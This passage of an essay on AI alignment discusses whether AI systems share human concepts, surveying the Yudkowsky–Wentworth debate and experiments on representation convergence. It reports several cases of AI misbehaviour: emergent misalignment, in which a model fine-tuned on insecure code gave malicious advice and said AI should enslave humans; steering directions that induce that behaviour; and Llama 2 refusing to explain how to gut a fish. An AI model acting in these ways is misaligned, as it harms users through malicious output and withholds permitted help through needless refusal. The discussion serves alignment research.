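It is hard to say exactly which concepts are reflective. One list in the thread classed "appealing" as reflective but not "apple", "gluon" or "marriage". A reader disagreed about "marriage", because after a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may say that the couple were never married and a neighbour may say that they were, depending on how much weight each gives to religion and law. Values do seem to be mostly reflective, though. People care a great deal about their own happiness and pain, whereas a robot built to minimize the amount of blue in the universe has to consider itself only if it is blue.

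Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about the motivation problem. He doubted that machine learning could robustly point an AI in any direction its builders chose, even if what they wanted had a fairly short translation into the AI's concepts. Wentworth replied that they probably did not disagree about this, because he did not expect such training to work robustly either. He hoped for other methods, such as finding the part of a system that searches for plans and giving it a new target. Wentworth therefore seems to have overestimated how much of Yudkowsky's pessimism rests on AIs having alien concepts. One commenter thought that on MIRI's view the chance of doom would stay above 90% even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true.

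About eighteen months later, Wentworth returned to reflective concepts. He found it obvious that an AI would not use "easy to understand" internally the way people do. But he suggested, without being confident, that "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans. The AI would then use the concept to model people, and engineers could perhaps use it too, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it.

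This is a good answer to the claim that the AI would lack such concepts, because facts about human minds are part of the AI's environment. It helps less with edge cases, because an AI can check its model of what people find appealing only against people's reactions, and nobody has reacted to most of what an extreme optimizer could build.

Wentworth also argued that the first uses of a powerful AI need few reflective concepts, because he would want to use it for hard science and engineering, such as running uploaded human minds. He is probably right about the tasks, but judging whether a plan's side effects are acceptable requires human values. A commenter on the 2020 essay had pointed out that a model could be good enough at physics to design fusion reactors without containing any human values.

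His last point was about corrigibility, which Yudkowsky had described reflectively, as the way an AI would want another AI to behave if it were building that AI while prone to errors. Wentworth now suspects that the behaviour itself has a simpler description in terms of instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only as a means to something else. For example, someone fetching eggs for a cake won't wreck the kitchen to get them, because they need the kitchen for the rest of the recipe. This is still a conjecture, but if corrigibility is a natural concept of this kind, that could matter more than agreement about values, since people could still correct an AI whose idea of their values was wrong.

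### Whether better predictors keep human concepts

Yudkowsky had told Legg in 2008 that an AI can predict people from what they believe about ethics, without working out what they would approve of on reflection. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gave a reason to doubt this. The commenter argued that treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them, so an efficient model of anything closely tied to human behaviour should contain their values as fairly explicit variables. The commenter also expected, with less confidence, that it would contain the values people would reach by thinking further. An AI could better predict people's clumsy attempts to say what they want if it knew what they were trying to say, just as a teacher who knows the right answer to a maths problem can better predict students' mistakes.

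This is the argument that Legg's intuition lacked, but it works only if people's reflection leads to a definite answer. A critic replied that what people think they want doesn't extend coherently to circumstances far from ordinary life, and neither does what they would endorse after some idealized enlightenment. The Schiavo case suggests that people's values can fail to extend coherently even to decisions in a hospital. The critic also saw little reason for an AI to adopt these values as its own.

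Another participant expected strong AIs to agree with one another but not with us, because predicting the world much better than people do would require different concepts, and the best concepts would be similar for all of them. A four-year-old may think that governments do bad things because they contain evil people, and that replacing those people with good ones would solve the problem. An adult can follow this reasoning but would not base plans on it, and a strong AI might regard our values in the same way. The commenter acknowledged that the argument from here to disaster was unfinished, and twice wrote "inference step missing" in it.

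Better theories don't always get rid of older concepts. Physicists can explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules, but they still talk about temperature because it is a much simpler summary. Wentworth's theory predicts that concepts like temperature will survive, but it doesn't predict the same for the child's concept of "evil people", which was a poor summary from the start. Moral concepts could turn out to be like temperature or like "evil people".

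### A board of pixels

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay from later in 2024, argues that the world does little to determine concepts, and that two systems share concepts almost entirely because the systems are alike. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. Honeybees have a concept for the dance that tells them where to find nectar, and people learned it only through years of deliberate study.

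The essay's clearest example is a game on a six-by-six board of black and white pixels. A player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. A player with unlimited memory could store a separate rule for every pixel and would need no concepts. If the player's program has to be short, the concepts depend on the goal. A player who scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half should form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", while one who scores for black pixels in the middle sixteen and white ones around the rim should form "middle" and "rim". The essay argues that if the hypothesis holds only for systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

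In the comments, Wentworth accepted only that systems need similar surroundings to converge on the same concepts. He said that different senses slow convergence, but that capable minds overcome the difference. For example, people can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. He said that different goals and constraints should also lead to the same concepts, provided that they reward general-purpose ability and the system attains it. If such systems failed to converge, the hypothesis would be false. Weaker systems would use only some of the natural concepts, but from the same discrete list. A system could avoid the list altogether, but this could take exponentially more computation or data.

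This deals well with the camera and bee examples, but the pixel game is harder to dismiss. If every pixel on the board is initially set independently at random, no part of the board carries information about any other part, so the board has no nontrivial natural latent. Every useful grouping, such as "rim" or "top half", then comes from the scoring rule, which makes these groupings simple examples of value concepts.

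In the best reply, a commenter proposed putting both players on the same board. Each would then have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves, much as an AI living among people has to learn human concepts. But the two scoring rules conflict on 18 of the 36 pixels. The first player would still turn the top of the rim black to score, even though it would know that the second wants a white rim.

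## What experiments on trained networks show

Wentworth's claim that capable minds overcome differences in their senses can be tested, because some networks have learned only from images and others only from text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that such networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato, who thought the things we see are shadows of ideal forms.

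### Agreement on ordinary data

A trained network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and two inputs count as similar if their lists are similar. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. For each image, they found its ten nearest neighbours in a vision network and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many matched. Better language models matched the vision networks more closely. But the share that matched reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or real disagreement.

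The representations in text models match one another much more closely. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a translator between embeddings, the lists of numbers that models assign to pieces of text. They trained it on one model's embeddings of a million passages and another model's embeddings of a million different passages, so it had no matching pairs to learn from. It learned to produce vectors that a second network could not distinguish from genuine ones, while keeping similar passages close together and returning a passage to its original vector when translated there and back. On new passages from the same source, the translation was closer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 others in 82 to 100% of cases.

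This is good evidence for the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem leaves open whether anyone could compute the translation between two minds' concepts, and Jha and colleagues computed one for these models without a dictionary. But the models were all fairly small text encoders, so the result is little evidence about minds that differ more.

The translator did worse on medical records, which are unlike the passages it learned from. When translating between models built on different base networks, it picked out the right record only 1 to 60% of the time. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 84% to 1%, while the average cosine similarity between translation and target (1 means that they point the same way) fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Medical records probably resemble one another, so a small error is enough to pick the wrong one. A small average error can also hide such failures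 in the theorem's bounds.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) challenged the evidence for convergence between vision and language. When the neighbour test was repeated with a much larger pool of candidates, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger pools, so pool size does not explain the whole drop. In a small pool, both kinds of network may match a car with the same other car because no candidate is closer. In a large pool, the vision network's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

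Koepke and colleagues found that language and vision networks share coarse categories. When each neighbourhood covers 1% of the pool, the overlap stays stable as the pool grows. But longer captions stopped improving the match at 100 to 250 words, and recent language models with better reasoning scores no longer came closer to the vision network. So far, greater capability has not removed the fine-grained differences between learning from text and learning from images. Wentworth could reply that natural abstractions are the coarse categories, but the boundary of a category runs between close neighbours, where the networks disagree.

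Researchers also dispute whether the overall arrangement of concepts is converging. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger networks can score as more similar by chance. They corrected for this by shuffling which image went with which caption, across 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between similarity and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the whole arrangement of inputs, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction can remove a trend because it is applied to the best match over all layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, similarity still rose with the size of the language model. They consider global convergence an open question.

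Some of the similarity between networks may have nothing to do with the world. *Abstractions are not Natural* argued that systems share concepts because the systems are alike, and *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives this some support. On a similarity scale where 1 is identical, language models with random, untrained weights scored 0.864 and trained ones scored 0.612. Part of the untrained models' score may be the chance effect that Gröger and colleagues describe. Even so, a high score doesn't prove that two networks have learned the same things.

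### Inputs built to split the networks

Researchers can also search for edge cases directly. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with random noise and adjusted it until a network's internal activity at a chosen stage nearly matched its response to a natural image. From that stage on, the network treats the two images as nearly the same. When the match was at a late stage, people asked to sort the adjusted images into 16 categories did little better than chance, and many of the images looked like noise to them. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments. The images that people had trouble recognizing also tended to give other networks trouble, which suggests that much of the mismatch was peculiar to each network.

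Critics can easily object to tests on noise, since no one needs a classifier to handle it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used images that contain object-like forms. The study used four image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes meant to fool a network. For each pair of classifiers, a search program adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one classifier confidently labeled the image as, say, a lion and the other as a race car. The search produced 1,008 such images. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

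Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6 to 51.3% of the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers had to average 50%, because the two in a pair always disagree and a person has to side with one of them, so the informative result is that no classifier did clearly better than the rest. If one had shared the human concepts, it could have matched people on about 86% of its images while the others did badly. Even on images that all ten people labelled the same way, agreement stayed near 50%.

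Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that had not been used to make the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Agreement with people did not reliably increase with a classifier's size, accuracy or robustness.

These results resemble the commenter's prediction about plastic Christmas trees and support Yudkowsky's claim about boundaries. The classifiers had learned from the same kinds of labelled photographs and did well on ordinary ones, but they disagreed on images that a search had picked out. People mostly agreed about those images, so there was a human answer for the classifiers to converge on, which there may not be in the Schiavo case. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) reports the same pattern in face recognition.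 Six models made similar predictions about how alike random faces are, but clearly different ones about faces chosen to make them disagree.

Legg could answer that he expected good abstractions from machines with wide experience. The four targeted classifiers each have at most 200 million parameters and learned to sort photographs into fixed categories. Reznik and colleagues point to earlier work in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators made errors much like people's and did nearly as well as people on unfamiliar kinds of images. Nobody has yet shown that such classifiers would agree with people on images like these, and the experiment can't show how a much stronger system would classify them.

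### Typical faces and the most face-like image

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, used image generators to argue that complex concepts are easier to learn than Yudkowsky had expected. Nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like a human face, yet networks trained on photographs generate faces that look right, with no important feature missing. Grace suggested that human values might be learnable in the same way.

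Nate Soares of MIRI replied that if you asked such a system for the most face-like thing possible, the result would not look much like a human face. A commenter thought this was confused. The commenter took "most face-like" to mean the most probable output, and set a face generator's random inputs to zero to produce it. The result was a normal face.

The most probable face isn't the one that a recognizer would score highest. Someone who wants a very good essay wants the best one by some measure of quality, not the most probable one, which for a language model may be a single word. The measure has to stay accurate while they search for that essay, and generating typical faces does not test whether it would. A defender of Grace answered that she had claimed only that learned models leave nothing important out, and that success may not require a measure that stays accurate under every possible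 search.

Another defender proposed combining the two, with a scorer steering a generator that keeps the results close to ordinary examples. Critics agreed that this works for faces, because faces are common in the training images. They doubted it would work for planning, because most good futures would look strange to us and a planner limited to familiar outcomes couldn't reach them. One critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would struggle to produce good faces, however well a scorer steered it.

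The image experiments bear on both proposals. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier searches that could change every pixel. When these searches looked for images on which two robust classifiers disagreed, people often couldn't recognize anything in the results. Their own search was limited to images that a generator can produce, and it found object-like images that people classified consistently. Restricting the search therefore seems to help, but each classifier's confident label still matched people's choice only about half the time. However, this search was also looking for disagreement, and a search for the same generator's highest-scoring "lion" might well find a lion.

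*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that images matched to the late layers of a single network are unrecognizable, but shows that images matched to several networks at once can look natural. Wentworth would hope for this result, because it suggests that what the networks have in common is closer to human perception than what is peculiar to any one of them. An engineer could use this by accepting only outcomes that many separately trained networks score highly, but that would not remove errors that all the networks share. Matching the networks' responses to a real photograph is also easier than maximizing a score, which can push the score beyond anything a photograph produces.

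These searches all concern what images look like. Engineers also maximize reward models, which are closer to a concept of value. Kwa and colleagues seemed to find light-tailed errors in these models, which is mildly encouraging. But human ratings are only a proxy for value, and a much stronger optimizer would reach outputs that no rater has judged.

### A shared direction for bad behaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues report the most direct evidence that language models have a general concept of good and bad. They found it by accident while studying whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. When they asked this model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no. They then found that it also gave malicious advice and said that AI should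 enslave humans, though it often behaved normally.

The insecure code alone does not explain this, because the effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on numbers with bad associations, such as 666, produced some of the effect. Betley and colleagues concluded that the training data must implicitly contain malicious intent.

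Later experiments on base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants, suggest that training on insecure code did more than reverse the rules OpenAI had taught the model. After this training, a base model gave misaligned answers about 58% of the time when the conversation format labelled it as an assistant, and about 6% when it was labelled as a second user. After training on secure code, the figures were about 3% and 2%. The association between insecure code and other bad behaviour therefore seems to come at least partly from the text that models learn to predict, most of which people wrote.

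Soligo, Ed Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, looked for this association inside the networks. They fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on narrow sets of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, and every model they tested became broadly misaligned. They then subtracted the average internal activity during aligned answers from the average during misaligned ones. In a model with 14 billion parameters, this gave a direction described by 5,120 numbers. Adding it to a normal model's activity caused misaligned behaviour, and removing it from a misaligned model's activity largely restored normal behaviour.

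A direction taken from one misaligned model also worked on models trained on other harmful data, and the directions from different models had cosine similarities above 0.8. Two random directions in so many dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. Soligo and colleagues could train a model to give bad medical advice without becoming bad in general, but only by penalizing changes in its other behaviour. Becoming bad in general fitted the training data with a smaller change to the network, which may be why training tends to produce it. They warn that their measures of this tendency lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not tested how well the measures predict it.

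This supports the idea that "bad" is a natural concept for a language model, but it is weaker evidence that independent minds converge on the same concepts. Directions in two networks can be compared in this way only if the networks share an internal coordinate system, and these did because they began as copies of one model. Models of several sizes all became misaligned, which is better evidence of convergence, though they too had learned from human text.

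Two directions with a similarity of 0.8 can also diverge considerably. Moving 100 units along one means moving 80 units along the other and 60 units at right angles to it. Small steps can therefore have much the same effect in both models, but the sideways distance grows without limit as an optimizer goes further. Soligo and colleagues changed how models answered questions, but they did not have a model search for the outcome that scores highest on its concept of good.

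Yudkowsky had not predicted the result, but he welcomed it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes him calling it "possibly" the best AI news of 2025 so far. Yudkowsky reasoned that if many kinds of good behaviour are linked inside a model, training one affects the others, so people may be able to get more useful work out of AIs before they become dangerous. He did not expect this to last, because he thought the links reflected how poorly organized current models are and that a superintelligence would separate the behaviours. Alex Turner thought the result was bad news, because the effects of a small amount of narrow training had spread in a way researchers had not foreseen.

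Mowshowitz suspected that the models had learned which behaviour people regard as acceptable rather than what is good. He gives the example of trade and profit, which many people's moral intuitions condemn but which he thinks are beneficial. This boundary problem could remain even if every language model learned the same concept.

Yudkowsky and Soares later responded in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the result a minor positive update but doubt that the outcome would be good if a superintelligence pursued this "goodness" direction hard. The direction might give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. They cite Llama 2, an older Meta model that refused to explain how to gut a fish, as a sign that models misjudge even simple cases. The example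 shows that the model wrongly refused a harmless request, but it is weak evidence about extreme optimization, because newer models could correct such mistakes and still fail on cases nobody has thought of.

Their other objection is the motivation problem. They point out that current models change character after light training. Betley and colleagues' results with base models fit this well, since changing only the speaker's label made misaligned answers far more common.
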